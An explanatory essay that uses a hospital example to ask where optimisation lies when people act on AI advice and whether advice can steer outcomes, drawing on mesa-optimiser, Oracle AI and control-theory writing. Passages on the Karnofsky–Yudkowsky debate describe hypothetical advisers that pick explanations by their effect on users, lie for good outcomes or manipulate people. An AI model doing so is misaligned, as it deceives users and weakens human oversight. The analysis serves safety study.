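# Where optimisation resides when people act on AI advice, and whether advice can steer outcomes

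## What is an optimiser, and why ask whether an adviser is one?

Optimisation is the search for options that do well on some criterion. A route planner optimises when it compares roads by travel time, and a shopkeeper does when she tries different prices to see which brings in the most money. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, worry about optimisation because a powerful search for the wrong thing can do great damage. Some of them have hoped to avoid this danger by building AI systems that only answer questions and leave people to act. How much that helps depends on where the search happens when people act on the answers, and on whether answers can steer events even if the system that wrote them was not searching for anything.

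### A hospital adopts a target

Suppose a hospital manager asks a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, like the one behind ChatGPT) which target the hospital should pursue next year. The model suggests shorter waiting times. The manager agrees, writes this into the annual plan and tells the heads of department to meet the target. They try new rosters, move some clinics to the evening and change the order in which nurses see patients. They keep whatever shortens waits and drop the rest. A year later, patients wait half as long.

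An optimiser is a part of a system that searches among options and picks those that rank high on some criterion. The heads of department plainly did this during the year. The manager may have been an optimiser too, if she weighed several targets before choosing one. It is harder to tell whether the model was one, because the story includes only its answer and not how the model reached it.

A target is the goal, measure or end state at which somebody directs a search, here the waiting time. Waiting time is also a proxy, meaning that it tracks what people value only imperfectly. A hospital exists to make patients well, and staff can shorten a queue by sending people home too early. The model in the story is an adviser, an AI system that affects the world only through what people do with its outputs. Older texts call such a system an oracle. The manager's use of the answer is called adoption,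 because she took it as her own target and acted to reach it.

Influence is broader than adoption. An output has influence if a different output would have led to a different outcome. If the model had answered "fewer infections", the staff would have spent the year on hand-washing and ventilation, so the answer it gave had a large influence. But the manager could also have read "shorter waiting times", guessed that the answer reflected patients' complaints about not being told what was happening, and hired two more receptionists. The answer would then have changed what happened without anyone adopting it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) leaves this kind of response out of his mathematical model and includes only compliance, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At zero, the adviser's messages change nothing, and at one, the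 adviser is in effect acting through the person. Reliance is a good name for this fraction because it leaves "influence" free for the broader notion.

Steering is influence that moves outcomes consistently in one direction, whether or not anything intended it. Looking at one hospital isn't enough to detect it. If the manager had rolled a die to choose among six targets, the die would have influenced her hospital as much as the model did, but if three hundred managers had each rolled a die, their choices would have been spread across all six targets. If three hundred managers ask the same model and most of them get the answer "shorter waiting times", the model steers hospitals as a group towards shorter queues.

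That still leaves open why the model gives this answer. Perhaps waiting times come up a lot in the texts it learned from. Or suppose the company behind the model had tried several answers on managers and kept the one after which hospitals bought more of its scheduling software. That would be selection for effects, which means choosing outputs because of the outcomes they will bring about. The manager would see the same answer in either case. Telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of the model's history or inner workings, whereas steering shows up in the record of what hospitals did.

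### Running a search, or being the result of one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar but slightly stricter definition of an optimiser than the one above. The system must search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies, and it must explicitly represent the objective by which it scores them. On this definition, nobody can establish that something is an optimiser from its effects alone. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible shapes, so the optimising took place in the designer's head and ended before anyone filled the bottle.

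Like the bottle cap, a neural network is the product of a search. The learning algorithm goes through possible settings of the network's internal numbers and improves them step by step against some measure of error. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimiser. The network it produces need not search for anything. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs makes few mistakes because training reduced them, and it generally does no optimising of its own. But training can also produce a network that does its own search, such as one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan whose predicted result scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and its objective can differ from the one used in training. They compare this to evolution, though only as an analogy. Selection for reproductive success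 produced plants, which follow fixed rules, and humans, who search for ways to achieve their own goals and sometimes decide against having children.

Training the hospital's model, however intensively, does not make it an optimiser, and neither does the fall in waiting times. We can describe anything as if it were pursuing whatever it does, but the description is true and useless, because it makes even a bottle cap a perfect pursuer of the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

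Optimisation is worrying when it pushes coherently towards an unsafe objective, and the definition relies on the assumption that an internal search is enough to expect such a push. According to a footnote in the paper, nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If it is not necessary, the advice from the hospital's model could have a consistent direction even if a careful inspection found no search in the model.

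A system can also contribute to someone else's search without running a search itself or being the product of one. A colleague who suggests ideas while the manager thinks does this, and so does a printed list of last year's complaints. A contribution may be a candidate, which the searcher judges by her own standard, or a standard for judging candidates. In the hospital, the model's answer was a candidate for the manager, who could have rejected it, and then became the standard by which her staff judged every roster. Manager, model and staff together would roughly be what the researcher Alex Flint calls an optimising system if they tended to reach short queues from many starting points and returned to them after a disturbance. The whole can meet this definition even if some of its parts don't search for anything.

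### The proposal to build machines that only answer

The question of whether an adviser optimises arose from a safety proposal. If a very capable AI might act on bad goals, people could deny it robots, a bank account and a network connection, and let it only receive questions and return answers. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It reviews various methods of controlling such an AI and concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The obvious weakness is that people act on what they read, so a sufficiently persuasive oracle can still affect the world. Oberman traces this worry back to the beginnings of the proposal.

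In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another forum user reposted the relevant part of his essay as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky complained that the discussions of oracles he had seen assumed the machine wants something. Either it has bad goals and people must keep it confined, or its designers have managed to make it want to be helpful. He thought there was a third possibility, which he called a tool, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If the user dislikes that route, she changes a setting or ignores it, and the program has no goal that tricking her into taking it would serve.

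In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports what A is, what it would cause along the way, and which other actions score well. Programmers can replace the execution with a report wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. A forum reply, *Tools versus agents*, gives the example of a machine asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, and the other to kill all humans. The attraction of a tool is that a person can see both plans before anything happens.

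Karnofsky's tool is an optimiser by the definition above, because it searches among actions and ranks them. Hubinger and colleagues expressly count planning algorithms as optimisers. Karnofsky claimed that the search doesn't extend to the display's effect on the user, because nothing in the program scores the display by what the user will do after reading it. In the terms of the hospital case, he accepted a search inside the adviser but denied selection for effects.

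Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, disputed this point in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Reporting a plan seems trivial when the plan is a road route, but if the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence that it says will produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. Someone will then ask for explanations that people can understand. To supply them, the machine must model its user, predict what she will believe after each possible explanation, and choose among the explanations on that basis. The reporting step is then also a search over effects on a human mind.

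Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how such a search could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate, in a sense. Yudkowsky then varied the criterion. A machine that scores answers by how good the final result is, rather than by how accurately the user understands it, may say something false because believing it leads her to a good result. If it scores answers by her happiness, there is pressure towards persuading her to take drugs. Yudkowsky objected to the confidence people drew from the phrase "just make suggestions" when nobody had written down the mathematics of a machine that does so. He did not claim that any particular one of these failures was certain.

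In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a way round this. The machine would compute its plan and then print it by a fixed procedure that no goal drives. People would examine the printout, adjust the program and run it again until the plans looked safe. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could do this, since every action has countless consequences and something must decide which of them to mention. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and a machine that did not know people care about music might leave that out. Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly built interfaces that let people understand programs which do not think as people do. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, that people cannot follow how most AI algorithms work, and that nobody arrives at AI by extending ordinary software. Karnofsky found it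 plausible that a general AI would need a different approach from normal software, but he did not see why that favoured proving a design safe before running it. He suggested that the institute give examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed. Earlier, Yudkowsky had granted that an oracle whose thoughts people can read was "not unthinkable", though he expected it to be hard at the least. He also said that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion. This is an important gap, because the safety of advice depends on the answer.

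Both men were arguing about machines that did not exist, and the language model in the hospital is not quite what either had in mind. No programmer wrote it a separate reporting step that could stay fixed while the rest improved; the content of an answer and its wording come out of the same trained network. This takes away much of the comfort in Karnofsky's scheme. It does not prove Yudkowsky right, because a network may have learned to give clear explanations without comparing their effects on the reader each time, much as the cat-and-dog network learned to sort photographs. There is a further difference. Karnofsky's user brings the parameter P and asks for an action, whereas the hospital manager asked the model for P. Her chance to review the answer was real, but what she reviewed was three words that nobody could object to. The rosters and early discharges that followed from them came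 later, from her own staff, and the model had shown her none of them. (A separate argument holds that a sufficiently strong plan is dangerous no matter who or what wrote it.)

### Asking and doing in 2026

AI companies now sell systems that act, so the question may seem out of date. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, had about five million weekly users in mid-2026, and The Next Web reported that active users grew fivefold in the first half of the year. Requests for tasks of an estimated eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold. About a fifth of the users were not software developers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes the leading firms as moving from assistance to delegation, giving agents the tools and background information to finish complex tasks. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but the trend towards delegation is hardly in dispute.

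People still use AI for advice, however. OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into asking, doing and expressing. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, and doing as wanting the system to produce an output or perform a task. *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that 49% of messages in 2025 were asking. *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, but that asking was still the largest category outside work. The 2026 data cover only individual accounts and exclude Codex and company subscriptions, so they probably understate how much people use OpenAI's products for doing.

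Asking is also a broad category that includes factual questions, such as what the boiling point of ethanol is, from people who are not looking for a goal. Narrower counts give smaller numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations with its model Claude came from people who wanted a view on what to do next, such as whether to take a job. The habit looks more common when people are counted instead of conversations. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did. They were a small group of frequent chatbot users, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found people turning to ChatGPT for guidance on subjects as varied as finance,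 health, politics and technical faults, and raised the question of whether they trust it as readily on their health as on cooking.

The same model can both advise people and act for them. The hospital manager might ask it for a target in the morning, then give it access to the scheduling system in the afternoon so that it can rewrite the rosters itself. By the definition above, it was an adviser only in the morning. Whether a model is an adviser therefore depends partly on how people use it, and a company that sells agents may still be selling advice.

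It is still unclear where the optimisation took place in the manager's morning, since the manager chose the target, the staff did the work, and the model may not have searched for anything. It is also unclear whether a model's answers can steer, meaning move many hospitals in the same direction year after year, when no optimiser behind them has that direction as its target.

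## Where is the optimisation when a person and a model produce an outcome together?

Alex Flint, whose notion of an optimising system was mentioned above, doubts that we should begin by asking whether the manager, her staff or the model did the optimising in the hospital. In a 2020 essay, he treats everything involved, including people and tools, as one physical system and asks whether the whole system has a certain tendency. Whether anyone can single out one part as responsible is a separate question, and he thinks that often nobody can.

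### Flint's definition

An optimising system in Flint's sense moves towards one of a small set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, despite disturbances along the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. Flint calls the small set the target configuration set and the larger one the basin of attraction. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, the slopes are the basin and the bottom is the target.

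Flint gives a more interesting case, a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, light, power, building materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it. Left alone, they build a house. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders repair them. The basin is every arrangement of living builders and usable materials. The target set is the far smaller collection of arrangements in which the materials form a house that matches the blueprint. The system cannot recover from a fire that burns the timber and kills the builders, because that takes it out of the basin.

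Computer programs rarely recover like this. If someone changes a number in the middle of a calculation, the program usually gives a wrong result or crashes. Flint's exception is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving it a little in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program continues from the new number and reaches the same answer.

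Many systems settle down without being optimising systems. Billiard balls come to rest, but if someone moves one while the others are still rolling, they all stop in different places. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap from the previous section doesn't qualify either. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

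The hospital probably does qualify, but a year of falling waits is poor evidence for it, because fewer people may have fallen ill. Its response to a disturbance would be better evidence. If flu kept a third of the nurses off work in February and the heads of department rearranged clinics until the queue was short again, the hospital behaved like the builders. The target is still a problem, because "shorter waiting times" is a direction with no end state. Flint meets the same difficulty with a person who works to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit, and he accepts a gradient in place of a fixed end. Some of his critics concluded that a ranking of all states would work better than a set of targets. A hospital can avoid the problem by setting a number, such as an average wait of under four weeks.

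### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness, one of three dimensions Flint uses to describe optimising systems, is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, a system can absorb before it loses its tendency. The ball in the valley returns to the bottom after a push, but a fence across the slope stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over the fence. The robot also adds new weaknesses, because altering one memory cell may stop it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. Flint therefore sees no sharp line between systems that optimise and systems that don't.

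We can test the model's part in the hospital's robustness by asking whether the hospital would still recover without it. Suppose the manager asked her question once, in January, and the company withdrew the model in February. The staff would still deal with the flu and reach the target, so the model plays no part in the recovery, although it gave the hospital a direction. Suppose instead that she types in the latest queue figures every Monday and the staff change the rosters as the model recommends. Withdrawing the model would then weaken the hospital's ability to recover, perhaps badly.

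Duality is the extent to which we can tell the engine of optimisation from its object. A robot that moves a vase around a room is highly dualistic. It can cope if someone moves the vase, but a small fault in the robot stops the optimisation. A tree is at the other extreme, because no part of it does the growing while another part merely undergoes it. The tree as a whole grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling, makes up for lost branches, and can sprout a new trunk if felled. The hospital lies somewhere between. The staff are the engine and the queue is the object, but the staff are partly the object as well, because they changed their own hours and the order of their work to shorten the queue. The model is easier to separate, since its owner can switch it off without touching anything in the building.

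A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells will make it carry a vase to a different spot, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is hard to retarget, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

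In January the hospital is about as retargetable as the robot. If the annual plan said "fewer infections" instead of "shorter waiting times", the same people would spend the year on that goal with the same energy. By the autumn the hospital is harder to retarget, because it has evening clinics, new contracts and staff who have got used to them. The system is most sensitive to a change in one line of the plan, yet that line does no searching. The model wrote the line, or at least suggested it, and whether this amounts to steering depends on what it suggests to other hospitals. But one hospital is enough to show that the part of a system that searches need not be the part that sets the direction of the search.

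### Counting optimisation in bits

Flint's account does not give a single number for how much optimisation took place, so we cannot use it to divide an amount between a person and a model. An older proposal, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), does give one. It starts with a ranking of possible outcomes and a way of measuring how many there are, which can be plain counting if the list is finite. It then uses the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened. The amount of optimisation in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so each halving of the share adds one bit.

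Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks the results of three coin flips by number of heads. Only one of the eight equally likely results has three heads, so it scores −log2(1/8) = 3 bits. Four have at least two heads, so two heads scores 1 bit. Seven have at least one head, so one head scores about 0.2 bits, and no heads scores 0. Altair avoids calling the ranking a preference because that suggests a mind that holds it. Anyone can score the hospital's year on waiting times and then again on infections, and the second score may be close to zero.

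Suppose there are 1,024 possible plans for the hospital and everyone agrees on how good each one is, with no ties. The model shortlists the best 8, and the manager picks the best of those. Measured against choosing a plan at random, the final choice scores −log2(1/1,024) = 10 bits. The shortlist cuts the field to 8/1,024, or 1/128, which is 7 bits, and picking the best of the eight adds 3 bits. The bits add up because the chance of picking the best plan at random equals the chance of landing in the top eight times the chance of then picking the best of those eight, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. It looks as though the model did 70% of the optimising.

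The 70% figure depends heavily on the assumptions, above all that the model and the manager share a ranking. If the model ranks plans by queue length, the manager ranks them by patients' health, and the two rankings are unrelated, then the shortlist is a random set of eight plans on her ranking. The best of them will on average come about 114th, which is worth a little over 3 bits, nearly all of it from her own choice. But any plan she picks from the shortlist is in the model's top eight, so the outcome scores at least 7 bits on the model's ranking. The outcome is therefore much higher on the model's ranking than on hers, even though she chose freely and by her own standard. If the two rankings are exact opposites, the shortlist consists of her eight worst plans, and the best of these comes 1,017th, which is worth about 0.01 bits to her.

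The measurement also depends on the baseline. If 960 of the 1,024 plans are absurd ones that nobody would have considered, such as closing the hospital on weekdays, then only 64 sensible plans count. The model's cut to eight is then worth 3 bits, the same as the manager's choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what we expect to happen if nobody acts or if somebody takes a standard action. Altair illustrates how widely baselines can vary with a rocket that brings samples home from another planet. We can compare its landing spot with every point in the space between the two planets, or only with the places it could reach on its fuel. The more we assume we already know, the less optimisation we attribute to the rocket. Yudkowsky had noticed that people similarly give a machine no credit for solutions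 that seem obvious to them, because their baseline already includes a fair amount of intelligence.

Finally, the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the manager crosses out all but the best 128 plans, for 3 bits, before she consults the model. The model then cuts the 128 to 8, for 4 bits, and she picks the best, for another 3. The shortlist and the final choice are the same as before, but the model's share has fallen from 7 bits to 4. If she could have found the best plan without help, given a free month, then the model made no difference to the choice, but its share in the original calculation would still be 7 bits, so bits do not measure influence.

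Bits of optimisation do not measure effort or skill either. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts, and another asked how it differs from wealth and power, which also help people get unlikely things. A manager with twice the budget may reach a better outcome without searching any better. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and did not equate it with raw bits. He did think that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser, because it would be surprising without one. Another commenter objected that this depends on what we expect of the optimiser. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence that there wasn't one.

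It is also unclear when the model's 7 bits of optimisation occurred. Yudkowsky points out that for the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, the program was a single piece of optimisation, although the program itself had to work through every game. Similarly, one could credit the shortlist to the training that produced the model and regard each hospital's list as a by-product that takes little extra work. Most of the optimisation would then have happened in a data centre some years earlier, rather than in the hospital. The formula permits this because it takes a ranking, a baseline and an outcome, and someone has to decide which stages of the history to compare.

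### Selection, control and a year that happens only once

The shortlist example is unrealistic because it assumes somebody could look up the result of each of the 1,024 plans. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) explains the problem by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can produce any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice counts. For example, a computer program might try thousands of settings and output the best one. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its fins, but it cannot go back to find out how a different turn at the start would have gone.

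We can measure selection in bits fairly objectively, because the options and the scoring rule are given and we can compare the result with a random pick. But measuring control requires judgements about paths the controller never took, what would have happened without it, and often what it was aiming at.

If the model really compared plans, it produced its shortlist by selection. The hospital was exercising control, since it carried out only one plan and the results of the other 1,023 are guesses. The 10 bits therefore rest on the plan's predicted rank. If the predictions were poor and the chosen plan was actually the 256th best, the hospital got only 2 bits. Demski makes the general point with a controller that searches for good actions inside its own picture of the world. The search can be no better than that picture allows, while the controller's success depends on what actually happens.

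The heads of department's trial and error with rosters is harder to classify. It resembles selection, except that each trial roster affected real patients while it lasted. Demski discusses a similar standard problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and every pull wins or loses money. The options stay the same from one pull to the next, but Demski counts it as control because every try matters in itself. When people and models work together, the model can often make mistakes that affect nobody, while the people's mistakes have real consequences. A model can compare a thousand rosters overnight without affecting any patients, whereas the staff can try perhaps a dozen in a year, and each bad one leaves somebody waiting in pain.

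Control does not require search. Hubinger and colleagues counted only systems that search internally as optimisers, and Demski wrote partly in response, because that definition excludes some powerful systems. Demski's examples include a bottle cap, which senses nothing and does nothing, and a thermostat, which corrects the temperature whenever it drifts. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down anywhere inside it. A guided missile may track its victim's position and still steer by formula. A chess program controls the game through search, comparing huge numbers of moves before it makes one, and using search is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

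A manager and the model they consult every Monday are together like the chess program if the model compares possible rosters each time, and closer to a thermostat if it has merely learned from thousands of management texts to recommend another clinic whenever the queue grows. The queue could stay short in both cases, so failing to find a search inside the model would not show that the model plays no part in controlling the hospital.

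Selection and control can also nest inside each other. Engineers use search to design controllers, and choosing which option to examine next in a search is itself a small control problem, because the time spent can't be recovered. Demski tried several ways of drawing a sharp line between the two, such as whether feedback is perfect or whether one choice affects the next, and found counterexamples to each. Demski also considers the view that selection and control are two types of analysis and that some objects need both. That seems right for the hospital, where we look at the options and the scoring to judge the shortlist, and at what happened to patients to tell whether the hospital was on course.

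### The right to decide and the power to decide

So far the manager has read all eight plans and picked the best. A busier manager might take the one at the top of the list. The model would then have supplied all 10 bits, although she would still have the same right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic theory of this situation. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they hardly control, and the board may in turn be controlled by executives who approve whatever the divisions propose.

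The explanation is that information costs effort. In the model by Aghion and Tirole, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit of B. The agent's favourite brings her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well their interests agree. By working at it, she learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since some of the projects are very bad and she can't tell which. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

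EB + (1 − E)eαB.

In the middle case, the principal has the right to overrule the agent but would be unwise to do so. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

She gains (1 − eα)B per unit from raising E, so she checks more until the extra effort outweighs that gain. Suppose the agent always has a proposal (e = 1), B is 100, and the effort of checking with probability E reduces her benefit by 50E². If his proposals are worth 60 to her on average, she checks 40% of the time and he in effect decides in the other 60%. If his proposals improve to 95, she checks 5% of the time and he in effect decides in the other 95%. Yet she is better off with the better adviser by her own standard, even after subtracting her effort.

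This theory describes the position of a hospital manager advised by a language model well, but its account of the agent fits the model less well. Aghion and Tirole's agent works harder at finding projects when his boss interferes less, because he gains privately from getting his way. They show that a firm therefore does best with somewhat overloaded managers, who cannot stifle this initiative. A language model has no obvious initiative to stifle, so an overloaded manager loses control without getting more effort in return. To decide how much to check, she still needs to know only α about her adviser, whatever its motives. For a model, α can be below 1 because the texts it learned from describe other hospitals. The theory also assumes that she knows α. If she overrates the model, she will check less than she should for her own good.

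Urgency has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can delay a project while she investigates, but she loses the profit in the meantime. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it, and if α is high enough she approves it without investigating at all. A manager who must submit her annual plan on Friday is in this position.

Formal authority is still useful when she is ignorant. In a variation on the model, one of the projects would harm her, and the agent can give her evidence she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. This partly answers Yudkowsky's earlier puzzle about what a human's approval adds to a machine's suggestion. Requiring her approval can force the adviser to produce evidence, provided she can check it. When she cannot check the reasons for a suggestion,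 her approval adds much less. A right she seldom uses can also matter in Flint's terms, because a manager who would reject a disastrous plan makes the hospital more robust even in years when no such plan arrives. The bits for any one of those years would not measure this robustness.

Real authority is hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom decisions benefit, finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, or counting how often the boss overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count misleads if subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to reject. It also misleads for a hospital that accepts 95% of a model's suggestions, because the manager may have examined each one and agreed, or she may have examined none.

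### Objections, and whether the question has one answer

The hardest objection to answer about Flint's definition concerns programs that find the best answer in one go. To find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve, a program can work out a formula for the slope, set it to zero and solve the equation. It finds the exact optimum without ever having a rough answer that gets better, and anyone who tampers with the calculation halfway will probably ruin it. One defence is to look at the piece of computer memory where the answer ends up. Before the program runs, this could contain any number, and afterwards it contains the right one, so there is a large basin and a small target. But a program that always writes a zero passes the same test, and a definition of optimisation should explain why the equation-solver is more of an optimiser than that program.

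Counting bits works better here, because across a thousand different curves the solver will find the lowest point every time, while the other program will succeed only when that point is at zero. But the solver never compares options, so it isn't an optimiser if that means a part that searches among them. The same may be true of a language model that writes a good shortlist straight off. Its 7 bits would be real, given the ranking and the baseline, but they wouldn't show that it had searched.

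Another group of objections concerns what to include in the system and how to describe its states. Anyone can enlarge a basin at will by adding imaginary variables that always return to zero, but Flint counts only real physical arrangements, which excludes such variables. Another objection is that a metal bar that is hot at one end evens out from almost any starting pattern of temperatures, so it might count as optimising for evenness. Flint's remarks on the universe as a whole suggest an answer. The universe drifts towards disorder, but disordered arrangements make up almost all the possible ones, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin and the optimisation is extremely weak at best. The same holds for the bar if we count arrangements of atoms, but if we count temperature patterns, the target looks tiny. The reply therefore works only for people who have agreed on what to count, and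 critics have doubted that there is a neutral way to settle that.

In the hospital example, the choice of system boundary has practical consequences. If the boundary encloses only the building, the model's answer is a small outside disturbance that gave the system a new target. If it includes the company that trains the model, the answer comes from a part of the system that the company may go on adjusting. If it includes patients' homes, some arrangements with a short queue turn out to contain people who are ill in bed because staff discharged them too early. All three descriptions are accurate, but judging whether the target was a good one requires including patients' homes, and explaining why many hospitals chose it requires including the company.

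The tree raises the deepest doubt about locating optimisation in one part of a system, because it optimises but has no separable optimiser. Its DNA is a poor candidate, since DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and damage to the DNA of one cell hardly affects the tree. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it does not drive the growth of this one. Flint reasons similarly about the human liver. A person trying to get rich would fail without a liver, which raises the question of whether the liver is optimising for wealth. He replies that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, that the liver is necessary to it, and that nothing further need be true about which part does the optimising.

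This is right about trees and livers, but the question "where is the optimisation?" does have an answer for the robot with the vase. The robot does the searching, removing it ends the tendency, and a small change to its memory changes the target. The question has one answer only when all the tests pick out the same part, as they do here. In the hospital they pick out different parts. The staff do the searching and most of the recovering, while the target is in a line of the plan that the model suggested. The manager has the right to change the target, but may not have the power to if she has no time to check. How many bits the model contributed depends on a baseline that somebody has to choose. A person who wants to weaken the push towards short queues should therefore look at the staff and their incentives, while a person who wants to redirect it should look at the sentence in the plan and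 at whatever produced that sentence.

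## Can an output steer outcomes if nothing chose it for that purpose?

The line in the hospital's plan could lead to shorter queues even if nothing that produced it was aiming for them. The model's output included a target, the manager accepted it, and her staff shortened the queues by searching for ways to reach it. Neither the model nor the manager had to do any searching for this to happen.

### A dial that searches for nothing

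The set point of a thermostat, meaning the temperature on its dial, works much like the model's three words. The rest of the device compares the room's temperature with this number and switches the heating on or off. The set point does no searching, but it determines the temperature the room reaches. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23 degrees, the room settles at 23, whether the day is mild or cold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the thermostat as an example of a system whose goal comes from outside, since a person sets the temperature. But if a cat brushed against the dial and moved it to 23, the room would get just as warm as if a person had wanted that temperature.

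A set point does not always have this effect. Chin and colleagues note that the heater may be too weak to reach it in a blizzard. Similarly, a hospital with too few nurses may miss its target. Turning the dial also changes nothing if the wire between the dial and the heater breaks. In the hospital, the manager plays the role of that wire, and she can ignore the model. Only measurement can show how often people in her position do.

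The comparison also gives the model slightly too much credit, because whoever decides what the goal means supplies part of the direction. A setting of 23 degrees means the same thing on every thermostat, but "shorter waiting times" could mean the average wait, the longest wait or the wait for a first appointment. A hospital can cut its average wait while a few patients wait a year.

### One target in sixteen

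To separate the adviser's contribution from the organisation's, suppose a model names one target at random from a list of 16. The hospital adopts whichever target the model names, and the staff then find the best of 1,024 plans for it. Each target has a different best plan. Before the model answers, an observer who knows all this faces 16 equally likely outcomes. Afterwards she knows which one will happen, so the answer carries log2(16) = 4 bits of information about the outcome.

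Bits of optimisation are measured against a ranking, so these bits don't count as optimisation. If the manager had ranked the 16 targets before she asked, the model's random pick would land on average at place 8.5, the middle of her ranking, and would be as likely to be her worst target as her best. The same is true of any other ranking fixed beforehand. Once the model has answered, anyone can draw up a ranking with that target at the top and credit the model with 4 bits of optimisation, but they could do the same for any of the 16 targets, even if a die had picked it.

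The staff's plan, on the other hand, is the best of 1,024 by the adopted target, which amounts to 10 bits of optimisation. If a 16-sided die supplies the target instead of the model, the staff still find the best plan for it, so the 10 bits remain. If the model supplies the target but the staff pick a plan at random, the 10 bits disappear, and so does the model's influence, because its answer no longer affects which plan they carry out. An organisation that is good at reaching its targets is therefore more exposed to the influence of whoever supplies them than one that makes little effort.

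The answer's influence falls quickly when the hospital follows it only some of the time. If the hospital follows the answer half the time and otherwise draws a target by its own lottery, the named target is chosen with probability 1/2 + 1/32, or about 53%, and the information in the answer falls from 4 bits to about 1.2.

### When the suggestions lean

The random model influences every hospital that consults it but, like a die, doesn't steer them toward any particular target. Suppose instead that 300 hospitals consult a model that names "shorter waiting times" half the time and spreads its other answers evenly. About 150 hospitals will spend the year on waiting times, and about 10 on each of the other 15 targets. This second model is steering the hospitals, and we can test for that without relying on hindsight. We find the most common target among the first 150 hospitals, then count how often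 it appears among the other 150. The count will be about nine with the random model and about 75 with the second model.

The information in each answer is highest when the answers have no common direction, and it falls as the lean grows. The leaning model's answer carries about 3 bits, and the answer of a model that always said "shorter waiting times" would carry none, because the observer could predict it. That model would still send all 300 hospitals the same way, and if its stock answer changed, all 300 would change course, so observed information is a poor measure of steering.

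A model's answers can favour some subjects without anyone intending it. A program that learns to continue text tends to repeat what is common in that text, so if managers write about queues far more than about infections, its answers will probably mention queues more often. The wording of the question may matter too. A manager who asks "Which target should we hit?" is likely to get something with a number, but if she asks what her patients complain about, she might hear about rude receptionists. The size of either effect has to be measured for each model.

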